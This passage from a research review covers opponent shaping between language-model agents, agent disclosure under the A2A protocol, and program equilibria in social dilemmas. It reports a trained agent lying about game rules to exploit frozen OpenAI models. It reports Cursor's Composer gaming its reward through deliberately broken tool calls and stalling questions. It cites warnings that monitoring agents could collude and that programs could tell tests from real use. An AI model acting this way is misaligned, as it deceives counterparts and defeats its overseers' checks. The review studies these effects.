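The cooperators in Trust-and-Split had learned to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. They did very well with one another, scoring 49.9 each, but greedy agents took most of their gains. Advantage Alignment agents benefited somewhat less from cooperation but were much better protected against greedy agents. As in the experiments with small networks, they reciprocated with their equals but somewhat exploited agents that never retaliate, taking more than an equal share from unconditional cooperators.

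In each of the two negotiation games, two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents, which the averages don't show. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. Mutual defection is one, so the method does not move two agents that already defect all the time. Piche and colleagues give a more practical reason for the failed runs. The software that generated the moves and the software that trained the model came to assign different probabilities to the model's words, which corrupted the updates and degraded the model's language.

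In a separate comparison with three runs per setting, removing the added term made the agents greedy in every game. Removing the games against older copies also made them greedy in Split No-Comm, where their average fell from 111 to 83. The older copies exposed the agents to more varied opponents, as the mixed pool did in Weis and colleagues' experiments, but here they were not enough on their own to prevent greedy behavior.

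Instructions alone achieved less. Piche and colleagues told an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what this meant in each game. The model followed this strategy in the prisoner's dilemma but didn't cooperate reliably in the two negotiation games.

### Agents trained to exploit

An agent that does well against fixed opponents may still have a weakness that a learning opponent would find. Piche and colleagues therefore froze a trained Advantage Alignment agent and used ordinary training to maximise a new agent's return against it. On average over eight runs, the new agent learned to cooperate, because nothing else it tried earned more.

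They did the same to GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, in Trust-and-Split. The much smaller Qwen agent began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, or roughly 3,200 games at 64 per step. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, and that it therefore valued the coins more and should get them. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such claims and used its reasoning for arithmetic.

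A single run against GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, gave a similar result after about 150 steps. The researchers could use this model only through OpenAI's paid interface, so the run needed no more than black-box access. It took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees.

Neither OpenAI model learned during these games, so this was not opponent shaping. The Qwen agent found a strategy that worked well against a fixed opponent and included deceiving it about the rules. A shaping term calculated from payoffs and learning steps does not account for this tactic, which changes the other agent's beliefs within a single conversation. A model that checked the rules for itself would resist the deception, but both OpenAI models were running with low reasoning effort.

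The Advantage Alignment agent withstood the kind of test that both OpenAI models failed, but only against one kind of attacker, which started from the same Qwen model and used ordinary training. Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they tested robustness by experiment and cannot guarantee it in the worst case.

### Larger models, free conversation and strangers

The largest model trained with a shaping method in these two studies had seven billion parameters. GPT-OSS-120B served only as a fixed target. The ShapeLLM researchers leave open whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others.

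Advantage Alignment can fail when it is moved to another model of similar size. Piche and colleagues ran it on Olmo3 7B Instruct in Trust-and-Split with the settings they had chosen for Qwen, and all three runs broke down after about 400 steps, with malformed output. This shows that the recipe is fragile, but the method may still work on Olmo3 with adjusted settings, which they didn't try.

Stronger models may also behave differently at the start of training. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found in *Benchmarking Cooperation-Sustaining Mechanisms and LLM Agents in Social Dilemmas* that recent models consistently defect in dilemmas played only once, with or without explicit reasoning. They also cite reports that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. These results don't predict behaviour in a repeated game, but they make it risky to assume that larger models will begin training as cooperatively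 as the small ones did.

Trust-and-Split is the only one of these games in which agents can converse freely, and each agent can send just one message per round. ShapeLLM's agents can communicate only through their choice of letter. Trust-and-Split has ten rounds, one kind of good and a fixed rule for dividing it, and its agents cannot refuse a deal, sign a contract or call in a third party.

Evidence about separately trained agents is also limited. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated fairly well with cooperators from separate training runs, and a new agent learned to cooperate with a frozen one, but all these trained agents started from the same Qwen model. When two Advantage Alignment agents played each other, they came from the same run, so their cooperation might depend partly on shared habits, such as how they phrase an honest message or how soon they forgive a greedy claim. Pairing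 agents from different runs, and then from different base models, would test this.

ShapeLLM also requires a co-player that keeps learning. The co-player's weights changed after every episode in direct response to the shaper's play, while the weights of the two OpenAI models stayed fixed. The danger of shaping in the strict sense therefore depends on whether deployed models learn from their interactions with other agents.

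## How much do today's AI agents know about one another?

LOLA's shaping calculation runs in a training program that has access to both agents' parameters. The agents only play the resulting moves. Similarly, the developers of deployed AI agents can read and use information in training that the agents can't find out during a conversation. A language model normally can't read even its own weights while it runs. Whether one company's agent can shape another's by LOLA's method therefore depends mainly on what the first company knows.

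### Which weights are public

The company behind a closed model runs it on its own servers and sells access to the replies, while anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores both kinds on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), an overall measure of what a model can do. The table shows some of the models from its May 2026 list.

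| Model | Developer | Weights | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | Closed | 159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Closed | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Closed | 156 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | Closed | 155 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | Open | 152 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Open | 147 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | Open | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open | 141 |

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the gap at three months and 7 points.

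The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, but warns that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap on private tests. For cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. By any of these estimates, downloadable models are less than a year behind the strongest ones, so a company could plausibly build a commercial agent on them.

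However, a downloaded model is only part of an agent. The company that runs the agent adds instructions and tools, and may train the model further. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, both players started from the same open-weight model, and almost everything they learned went into their adapters. A company could deploy an agent like this and keep the adapter secret, even though the weights of the much larger base model are public.

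### What agents disclose through A2A

Agents from different companies need a common format for exchanging work. Many use Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organisations supported it a year later, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

Some uses of A2A involve parties with partly conflicting interests. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes how Google Cloud and PayPal are extending the protocol so that shopping agents can deal with merchants' agents over product search, pricing and delivery. Huawei uses it between Celia, the assistant in its operating system, and agents inside other companies' apps.

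Under Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, an agent publishes an agent card, a file describing how to reach it and what it can do. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from 2025, includes fields for the agent's name, provider, version, skills, accepted formats and login requirements, but none for its weights, training objective or learning rule. Google intended agents to cooperate "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations".

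The first stable version, from March 2026, keeps this principle. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that a client cannot access the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This amounts to black-box access, in which the client sees the card, the messages and results, and the state of each task, such as "working", "completed" or "rejected".

The version number on an agent's card doesn't reliably show when the agent has learned something new. Google let providers choose the number's format, and the number may refer to the software that handles the protocol. A provider could retrain its agent every night without changing the number. Version 1.0 of the protocol also lets providers sign their cards cryptographically, which helps a client confirm who published a card but not which model is running.

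Two companies could still agree to disclose more. A2A messages can carry structured data, and the specification includes a metadata field for anything the parties want to add. The companies could use the protocol to send a file of weights or a statement of objectives, but it doesn't require either.

### Instructions, rewards and private goals

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy a laptop for no more than $900. The company that runs the agent uses a system prompt, a text that the model reads before the conversation starts, to instruct it to favour certain shops. Another company developed the model, chose the rewards used to train it, and may train it again.

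A merchant's agent trying to get a good price today would benefit from knowing the shopping agent's $900 limit and hidden instructions. To influence how the shopping agent bargains after its next update, the merchant would instead need to know the rewards used in that update, because they determine how the weights will change. The shopping agent might reveal its limit while bargaining, but the rewards needn't come up in the conversation, and it may have no reliable information about them.

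Developers seldom have a reason to publish their exact rewards. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, goes further than most. Cursor makes a code editor, and its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain gives a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

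0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jain adds that the real reward also takes into account how long a suggestion is and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Even a developer can misjudge what its own reward will teach. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two such cases in Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In one, the developers initially discarded any training example in which Composer incorrectly called a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

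Later, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It edited less and less until the developers changed the reward again. An outsider who knew only that Cursor rewarded good edits would probably have predicted that Composer would edit more.

A similar detail could determine whether a merchant's agent responds to bargaining pressure. Suppose its developer discards every negotiation that ends without a sale, then trains the agent to favour sales that earned more than the average sale. Overpriced offers would look successful as long as a few customers accepted them, however many others walked away. A shopping agent that refused such offers would give up purchases without teaching the merchant's agent anything, like the responder who faced an insured proposer in the ultimatum game.

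### Do deployed agents learn from their interactions?

Most language models don't change their weights between releases. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most providers other than Cursor trained on fixed data sets or used paid labellers, and released a new model every few months. This is a competitor's general description, not a survey. A provider may also train its next release on old conversations, but that release may have a different design, data and rewards, so a gradient step from the current weights predicts the next release's weights poorly.

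Cursor's products are exceptions. In 2025, the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to send out a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. By March 2026, it could release an improved Composer as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor:

1. collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' interactions with the current version,
2. turns users' responses into rewards,
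3. adjusts all the model's weights, and
4. tests the new version and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse.

Tab is close to the naive learner of the shaping literature. Jain gives its gradient as:

∇J(θ) = average of ∇ log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)

Here *s* is the state of the user's code, *a* is the model's suggestion and R is the reward. The average is taken over a distribution of situations that doesn't depend on θ. The update therefore treats users as part of a fixed environment, although they may change how they work in response to the suggestions.

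An outsider can therefore know a lot about how Tab learns without knowing any of its weights. The training process also includes decisions that LOLA doesn't model. Cursor can hold back a new version, and it changed Composer's reward when it noticed unwanted behaviour. If a user managed to make the model behave oddly, the developers might treat this as a fault and correct it.

One user also has very little influence. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, or about 25 million in 1.5 hours. If all of them counted equally in the next update, a programmer who accounted for 1,000 of them would supply 1/25,000 of the data. In the ShapeLLM experiments, by contrast, the co-player learned only from its games with the shaper.

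The credit rule from Meulemans and colleagues shows how this affects the incentive to shape. Suppose a learner updates on a batch of *B* interactions, and a company's agents take part in a share *s* of them. One move by such an agent has about 1/*B* of the influence on the update, and the company benefits from the update in *sB* later interactions:

incentive to shape, relative to a sole partner = (1/B) × sB = s

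A company with 1% of the traffic therefore has about one hundredth of the incentive to give up a payoff now to get a more cooperative partner later, because others who deal with the learner receive most of the benefit. This could change if AI companies train separate versions for individual customers, and Jackson and colleagues say Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to specific organisations. If a version learned only from one organisation, that organisation's share of the traffic would be 100%.

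Tab and Composer show that continual learning from users is practical at large scale. Neither bargains with other companies' agents, but a company could apply the same technique to an agent that negotiates. That agent's reward might then depend partly on how another company's agent behaved.

### Adaptation without new weights

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt through what it reads, as the frozen agent in Weis and colleagues' experiments did. A deployed language model may likewise become more or less accommodating during a negotiation. If the product stores notes about earlier conversations, this change can carry over to later ones.

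A2A lets clients continue an earlier exchange by sending its context ID again. The client can't see what the other agent stored from that exchange or how it will use it. For example, a merchant's agent might recognise a returning customer or start from nothing each time.

LOLA's formula doesn't apply when a model adapts within a conversation, because the model's weights don't change. Those weights and everything in the prompt determine how the model adapts. Anyone who has both can run the model on different conversations and observe how it responds, even without knowing the rewards used to train it.

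A company can do much of this even with a closed model. It can pay for access and open a new conversation whenever it likes, which resets everything the model picked up in the last one. Piche and colleagues did something similar with GPT-5 nano. For adaptation within a conversation, paid access therefore comes close to the simulation access that M-FOS requires. But the company still lacks the other agent's system prompt, stored memory and tools, which may matter as much as the model itself.

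### Five pairings

The table compares five situations. "Developer" includes the company that runs the agent, unless the two have different access.

| Pairing | What developers know | What the running agents know |
|---|---|---|
| Closed agents of rival companies | Everything about their own agent, but only the other's moves, agent card and published documents | The conversation and the agent card |
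| Closed agent facing an open-weight one | The closed agent's developer can read and run the other's base model, but not its private instructions, added weights or future rewards. The other developer has no such access in return | The conversation, plus whatever the closed agent learned by training against the downloaded model |
| Two copies of one model, working for different customers | The provider has the weights, training rewards and learning rule. Each customer knows its own instructions and goals | Their own instructions and the conversation. If they know they are copies, each can take its own inclinations as a clue to the other's |
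| Two agents trained by one developer | Both agents' weights, rewards and learning rules, including when each will update | The conversation, unless the developer gives them more |
| Agent facing a person | The agent's developer may have records of past conversations. Nobody can read the person's "parameters" or learning rule | The agent has the conversation and any stored memory. The person has the conversation and whatever the developer has published |

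Two copies of a model have identical weights but can have different goals. One customer may tell its copy to sell a car for as much as possible, while another tells its copy to buy the car for as little as possible. The agent card needn't name the model, so the copies might not know that they are copies. If the provider updates the model, both change at once. LOLA instead assumes that Alice can change her parameters while Bob's stay fixed until his next step.

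The prisoner's dilemma from the first section shows why this matters. If an agent cooperates with probability *x* and its co-player with probability *y*, the agent's expected payoff in one round is −2 − *x* + 2*y*. An agent that can change only *x* lowers its own payoff by raising it. If the two agents are copies in the same position, with the same instructions, then *x* and *y* both equal *p*, and the payoff is −2 + *p*, so someone who chose *p* for both would choose 1.

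Ordinary training wouldn't automatically lead to that choice. Standard methods credit each copy's moves only with that copy's own payoff and treat the other copy's behaviour as fixed, so each copy's contribution to the gradient favours defection. The provider has to account for the shared weights deliberately, for instance by rewarding the copies for their combined result.

People differ most from the co-player that LOLA assumes. A person may reason about the future, ask a friend for advice or refuse a profitable deal out of anger. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, an article about M-FOS, cites research in which some people punished an extortioner by lowering both players' payoffs. M-FOS's artificial co-players did not do this, except possibly other M-FOS agents. A shaper trained only against naive learners might therefore act as if people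 will give in, when some would retaliate.

### Does access exist only where nobody needs it?

Usually, only a developer that trained both agents has full white-box access to both. If it wants them to cooperate, it can reward them for their joint result, so it probably doesn't need gradient-based opponent shaping. Rival companies would probably benefit more from influencing how each other's agents learn, but they have the least access to those agents.

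The evidence supports the first half of this argument fairly well. In Trust-and-Split, joint rewards produced higher payoffs than Advantage Alignment when both agents had the same training, so an owner interested only in the total payoff would choose joint rewards. The Cooperative AI Foundation also reports that M-FOS stopped extorting its co-players when its reward was the average of all players' payoffs. It then led every co-player in the test to constant mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

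That last result required changing only one agent's reward. A company could use the same approach when it wants a good joint outcome but can't alter the other agent. Shaping might then still be useful, though the company would have to forgo the profits of extortion.

Agents from the same developer can also have different goals. When two customers use copies of one model to negotiate with each other, the provider has access to both copies, but the money at stake belongs to the customers, whose interests conflict. The buyer would object if the provider secretly trained the buyer's agent to maximise the two customers' combined profit. The provider has to decide whose interests to serve, or stay neutral.

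A developer may also have good reason to use its access to train agents to reciprocate, because greedy outside agents can easily exploit agents trained only for joint rewards. A company whose agents will deal with outside agents could train them in-house, where it has every agent's rewards, and rely on the resulting behaviour after deployment, as long as the training partners resemble the outside agents closely enough.

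The second half of the argument, that rivals have the least access, has more exceptions.

A company whose rival builds on an open-weight model can download that model and train against it as often as it likes. It doesn't necessarily need a large data centre. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the performance of frontier models within a year. The download doesn't include the rival's prompt or added weights, but for in-context adaptation it may be a good substitute for the real agent.

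Two companies may build their agents on the same open-weight model. Each company then starts with a reasonable guess about how the other's agent behaves, and it can guess that agent's weights more easily because both agents started from the same ones. But it still has to guess what the other's additional training rewarded and how that training changed the weights.

A company can simulate a rival using open models, closed models it pays to use, or its own older agents. This is getting cheaper as models do, but the company still has to guess the rival's reward.

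Companies usually can't dictate how a rival's agent learns. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that an industry standard might set this in some fields, and compares the idea with emerging standards for self-driving cars. Companies would then know part of the learning rule that a rival's agent uses, without anyone having to publish weights.

None of these exceptions gives a rival everything LOLA's formula requires. Open weights come closest to revealing the parameters, and a published training method such as Cursor's comes closest to revealing the learning rule, but the exact reward remains private in both cases. The argument about common ownership is therefore strong for gradient-based shaping of weights, but much weaker for shaping within a conversation, where a company can practise on a rival's base model without knowing any of the rival's rewards.

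## Does seeing inside each other help agents cooperate?

In the shaping experiments, Alice uses what she knows about Bob to influence what he learns. If each agent can see how the other decides, it can also base its choice on what the other is about to do. This can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, with no later round for reward or punishment. Game theorists have studied the idea since the 1980s, mostly with short programs written by hand.

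### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz's best-known program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself, and otherwise defects. With LOLA's payoffs, two players who submit it get −1 each. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects, and he can get at most −2. Neither player gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the game has only one round. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a program that always defects.

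The copy test is fragile. If Bob's developer renames a variable or adds a comment, both programs defect, even though they would otherwise behave identically. For their programs to cooperate, two companies would have to agree on the source code character by character.

Andrew Critch and colleagues studied a more tolerant program, DupocBot, whose name stands for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

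Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

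The same logic can lead to defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also examines CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots prove that both will defect, so both defect, even though each cooperates by default. CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot, but DupocBot defects.

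Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 program, εGroundedFairBot, simulates the other program instead of searching for proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without looking. The program simulating it then cooperates too, as does each program above that one, up to the original.

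Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider simulation-based programs more practical than proof-based ones (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024). These programs also respond identically to any two programs that behave identically, which removes the fragility of the copy test. But Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players. Cooper and colleagues extend it, and prove that simulation cannot reach every outcome available to Tennenholtz's programs unless the simulating programs share a source of randomness.

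### How errors in prediction compound

Suppose that Alice and Bob both follow the same policy, which consists of four probabilities:

- *s* is the probability that an agent predicts its co-player before it acts.
- *v* is the probability that it cooperates when it acts without predicting.
- *m_C* is the probability that it cooperates after predicting cooperation.
- *m_D* is the probability that it cooperates after predicting defection.

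Let *c* be the overall probability that an agent cooperates. Since the two agents are identical, *c* is also the probability that each predicts cooperation from the other:

c = (1 − s)v + s(m_C c + m_D(1 − c))

Solving for *c* gives:

c = ((1 − s)v + s m_D) / (1 − s(m_C − m_D))

For Oesterheld's program, *v* and *m_C* are 1, *m_D* is 0 and *s* is 1 − ε. With *s* = 0.9, the formula gives 0.1/0.1 = 1, so cooperation is certain. If *s* were exactly 1, the agents would predict each other forever, and nothing would determine what they did. The first equation would reduce to *c* = *c*, which is true for any value of *c*.

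If an agent misreads predicted cooperation as defection 5% of the time, so that *m_C* is 0.95, cooperation falls to 0.1/0.145, or 0.69. The fall is much larger than 5 points because the errors accumulate. With *s* = 0.9, a chain contains nine predictions on average before it reaches an agent that acts without looking. Each prediction has a 5% chance of turning cooperation into defection, and because *m_D* is 0, no later prediction can turn defection back into cooperation.

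The table shows some ways to limit the damage, all with *v* = 1. Reciprocity here is s(m_C − m_D), which measures how much more often an agent cooperates with a constant cooperator than with a constant defector.

| *s* | *m_C* | *m_D* | Cooperation with a copy | Cooperation with a constant defector | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
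| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

An agent that almost always predicts its co-player is hard to exploit, but small errors ruin its cooperation with a copy of itself. If it predicts only half the time, errors have little effect, but its reciprocity drops just below the one-half threshold from the first section, so its co-player does better by defecting. Forgiving some predicted defections, as in the last row, restores most of the cooperation and keeps reciprocity above the threshold, but it also benefits defectors.

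### Can transparent agents learn to cooperate?

People designed all these programs to cooperate. Hutter asked whether learning agents would find similar policies by themselves. Each agent's only parameters were the four probabilities above. The agents played a single-shot prisoner's dilemma and updated after every game. Each agent received 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 40 and its co-player nothing. To prevent endless recursion, an agent could predict its co-player at most 99.9% of the time.

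Unlike the labelled agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment, Hutter's agents could base their choice on the other agent's decision, and the LOLA agents among them also knew each other's parameters and payoffs. Hutter's version of LOLA kept the anticipating term. In most experiments, it calculated the exact return after the co-player's imagined step instead of using a linear approximation.

Each result comes from 100 runs of 1,000 learning steps, with a true step size of 1. Naive learners ended up always defecting, although policies like Oesterheld's were available to them. Their probabilities all started near one half, so at first neither agent reciprocated, and each could gain by cooperating less. The same happens to naive learners in the repeated game.

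Pairs of LOLA agents also defected if they assumed the other's step size was far below 1. When they assumed a step size of about 3, they cooperated almost every time. At much higher values, other outcomes became more common, but mutual cooperation remained the most likely. SOS agents, which weaken the shaping term in some situations, gave much the same results.

Naive learners could not even maintain cooperation. Hutter started some pairs close to Oesterheld's program, with *s*, *v* and *m_C* at about 95% and *m_D* at about 5%. These pairs cooperated at first, but began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. Against an agent that almost always reciprocates, cooperating unconditionally earns slightly more than reciprocating, because it doesn't set off chains of retaliation. Each agent therefore learned to predict less often, which removed the other's reason to cooperate.

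LOLA agents that started from the same policies kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps. Their shaping term counteracted the drift, because an agent that stops reciprocating teaches its co-player to defect. They also learned to forgive some predicted defections.

The agents cooperated slightly unequally. With an assumed step size of 1, the agent with the higher payoff in each pair averaged 29.2 and the other 28.7. The higher-scoring agent often defected on the rare occasions when it acted without predicting, and the other tended to be more forgiving. Payoffs also kept fluctuating, which Hutter interprets as the agents still trying to take advantage of each other.

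### Seeing decisions and seeing learning

Hutter's LOLA agents were transparent to each other in two ways. They could predict each other's moves and calculate how each other's parameters would change. Learning agents need both abilities to cooperate in a single-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose Alice knows everything about how Bob learns, but neither agent can predict the other's move. Alice cooperates with probability *x* and Bob with probability *y*. With LOLA's payoffs, Bob's expected return is −2 − *y* + 2*x*. Its slope in *y* is −1 whatever Alice does, so ∇₁∇₂V² is zero and the shaping term disappears. Alice cannot reward Bob for learning to cooperate, because her move cannot respond to his.

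| | Naive learners | LOLA learners |
|---|---|---|
| Moves cannot depend on a prediction | Defection | Defection, because the shaping term is zero |
| Moves can depend on a prediction | Defection | Mostly cooperation, if the assumed step size is moderate |

In a repeated game, the co-player's last move can replace the prediction, which is why the original LOLA agents could cooperate without reading each other's decisions as they played. Hutter found similar results in both settings, with cooperation most likely at moderate assumed step sizes.

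In Hutter's work, only the naive transparent reinforcement learners fail to reach cooperative equilibria. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) cites this work as showing that transparent reinforcement learners do not reach them, without limiting the claim to naive learners.

Transparency about learning matters less for agents that don't learn. Oesterheld's program cooperates with a copy of itself from the first game and never changes. If two companies deployed agents with fixed policies, each agent would need to predict the other's current decision, but neither company would need to know the other's training rewards or step size. Knowing how the agents learn matters if they still have to find a reciprocal policy, or if further training could make them abandon it.

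### Why Chicken is harder

Hutter also considered the principals, the companies or people who deploy the agents. Each principal chooses the step size that its LOLA agent will assume for the other agent, lets the agents learn for 1,000 steps, and receives the payoff from one final game.

Hutter compared the prisoner's dilemma with Chicken. In this version of Chicken, each driver gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. The table gives average payoffs, with the first agent's listed first.

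| Step sizes assumed by the two agents | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 28.8 each | 22.5 each |
| 3 and 3 | 29.8 each | 21.2 each |
| 3 and 1 | 29.4 and 29.6 | 33.0 and 9.8 |
| 3 and 10 | 29.1 and 28.7 | 39.4 and 1.0 |
| 3 and 30 | 29.6 and 29.6 | 38.8 and 1.2 |
| 30 and 30 | 23.9 each | 19.7 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, principals can easily settle on an assumed step size of 3, because it is close to the best choice against every alternative Hutter tested. Two principals who choose it get almost the full 30. An agent that assumes 3 gains no clear advantage over one that assumes 1, so principals have little reason to raise the assumed step size further.

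In Chicken, 3 is again about the best choice, but because an agent that assumes 3 exploits the other agent. It mostly goes straight while agents that assume 10 or 30 swerve. If both principals choose 3, each averages about 21, hardly more than the 20 they would average if one agent, chosen at random, always swerved.

The difference is in how retaliation affects Alice's own payoff. If she predicts that Bob will defect in the prisoner's dilemma, she gets 10 by defecting and nothing by cooperating, so retaliation is also her best reply. In Chicken, if she predicts that Bob will go straight, she loses 30 by retaliating and nothing by swerving. Swerving only for drivers who swerve would deter Bob if Alice kept to that policy. But once Bob has committed to going straight, every ordinary learning step moves her towards swerving.

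Agents benefit from responding to each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but in Chicken an agent can win by no longer responding. If Bob commits to going straight, transparency makes his commitment more effective because Alice can see it. One SOS agent in Hutter's experiments won this way by learning to go straight without predicting its opponent.

Good predictions also don't determine which driver should give way. Suppose swerving counts as cooperation and both drivers choose the best reply to their prediction, so *m_C* is 0 and *m_D* is 1. With *s* = 0.9 and *v* = 1, the recursion gives each a 53% chance of swerving. Their final choices are independent, so they crash in about 22% of games and average 11.6 each, much less than 20. Either driver could safely go straight if the other swerved, but Chicken is symmetric, so the game itself doesn't determine which one should. Game theorists call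 this an equilibrium selection problem.

LOLA agents can also cause the worst outcome. Hutter repeated the Chicken experiment with the straight-line extrapolation from the original LOLA and SOS papers. At high assumed step sizes, both drivers went straight. Swerving is the better choice when the other driver swerves less than 75% of the time, so two drivers who are going straight should both learn to swerve more. But each expected the other's next update to be a large step towards swerving, so both kept going straight. SOS was designed to prevent such arrogance, but it only keeps its update from opposing LookAhead's, and LookAhead made the same mistake.

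Repeated play seems to help agents cooperate more than seeing each other's decisions does. When Hutter's agents played Chicken repeatedly without predicting each other, both swerved more often than in the transparent single-shot game, across a wide range of assumed step sizes.

### How much transparency is enough?

Tennenholtz's programs and Hutter's agents have complete information about each other, but real agents would usually have less. Duclaux and colleagues asked what happens when a program sees only part of what its opponent will do.

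They prove that some information is useless for cooperation. Suppose Bob can replace a cooperating program with one that defects against Alice but looks the same to her. Her program must respond to both in the same way, so Bob gains by switching. If both players can always do this, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, however much else the programs reveal. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

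Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. If Alice knows only how Bob's program behaved in a set of tests, Bob can submit a program that passes them all and acts differently elsewhere. Tests can deter him only if his program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction. An A2A agent card has a similar weakness, since a provider can change an agent's behaviour without changing the card. A central question for any such scheme is therefore whether a company could prove that the model it disclosed is the one it runs.

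Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight hand-written programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. Each program received a list of probabilities for which of the eight it was facing. It cooperated if the opponents it was willing to cooperate with had a combined probability of at least a certain threshold. The researchers measured transparency as the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. Programs that earned more became more common over time.

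Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With signals based on how programs behave, when programs required a share of 80%, no simulated population reached full cooperation at 47% transparency, but every one did at 48%. When programs required a share of only 50%, the critical level was 14% with these signals and 7% with signals based on the text of the code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

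These thresholds depend on which programs are used, and some of the results assume a particular answer to an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold above which it always did. The general pattern is easier to trust than the percentages, and it fits the recursion, in which a cautious agent needs better information before it can cooperate.

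Duclaux and colleagues present this as a warning, mainly about AI agents that are supposed to check on one another. For these agents, "cooperation" means that neither reports the other, and transparency between them would make oversight less effective.

### Language models that read each other's programs

A policy is harder to read from a language model's weights than from a few lines of code, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked language models to write programs that play on the models' behalf. An opponent can then read the code that determines the moves.

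The researchers first tested how well models understand such programs. Models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they had also scrambled all the other names. Programs that made random choices were harder to classify.

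However, the test doesn't show whether models recognise reciprocity. Tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates both cooperate for ten rounds with a cooperator, so the test counts both as the same kind of correct answer. To find a safe partner or a victim, an agent needs to know how a program responds to defection.

In the main experiment, two agents based on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, wrote Python programs for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma or Coin Game. Each program received the other's current code as it played. The agents then saw the results and each other's code, and wrote new programs. Each pair repeated this ten times, in ten separate runs. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to deceive their opponent where useful.

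All three types generally earned the most against a cooperative agent. The other two types exploited cooperative agents only moderately. Agents instructed to deceive gained no large advantage from it, although they did write programs that seemed designed to mislead a reader.

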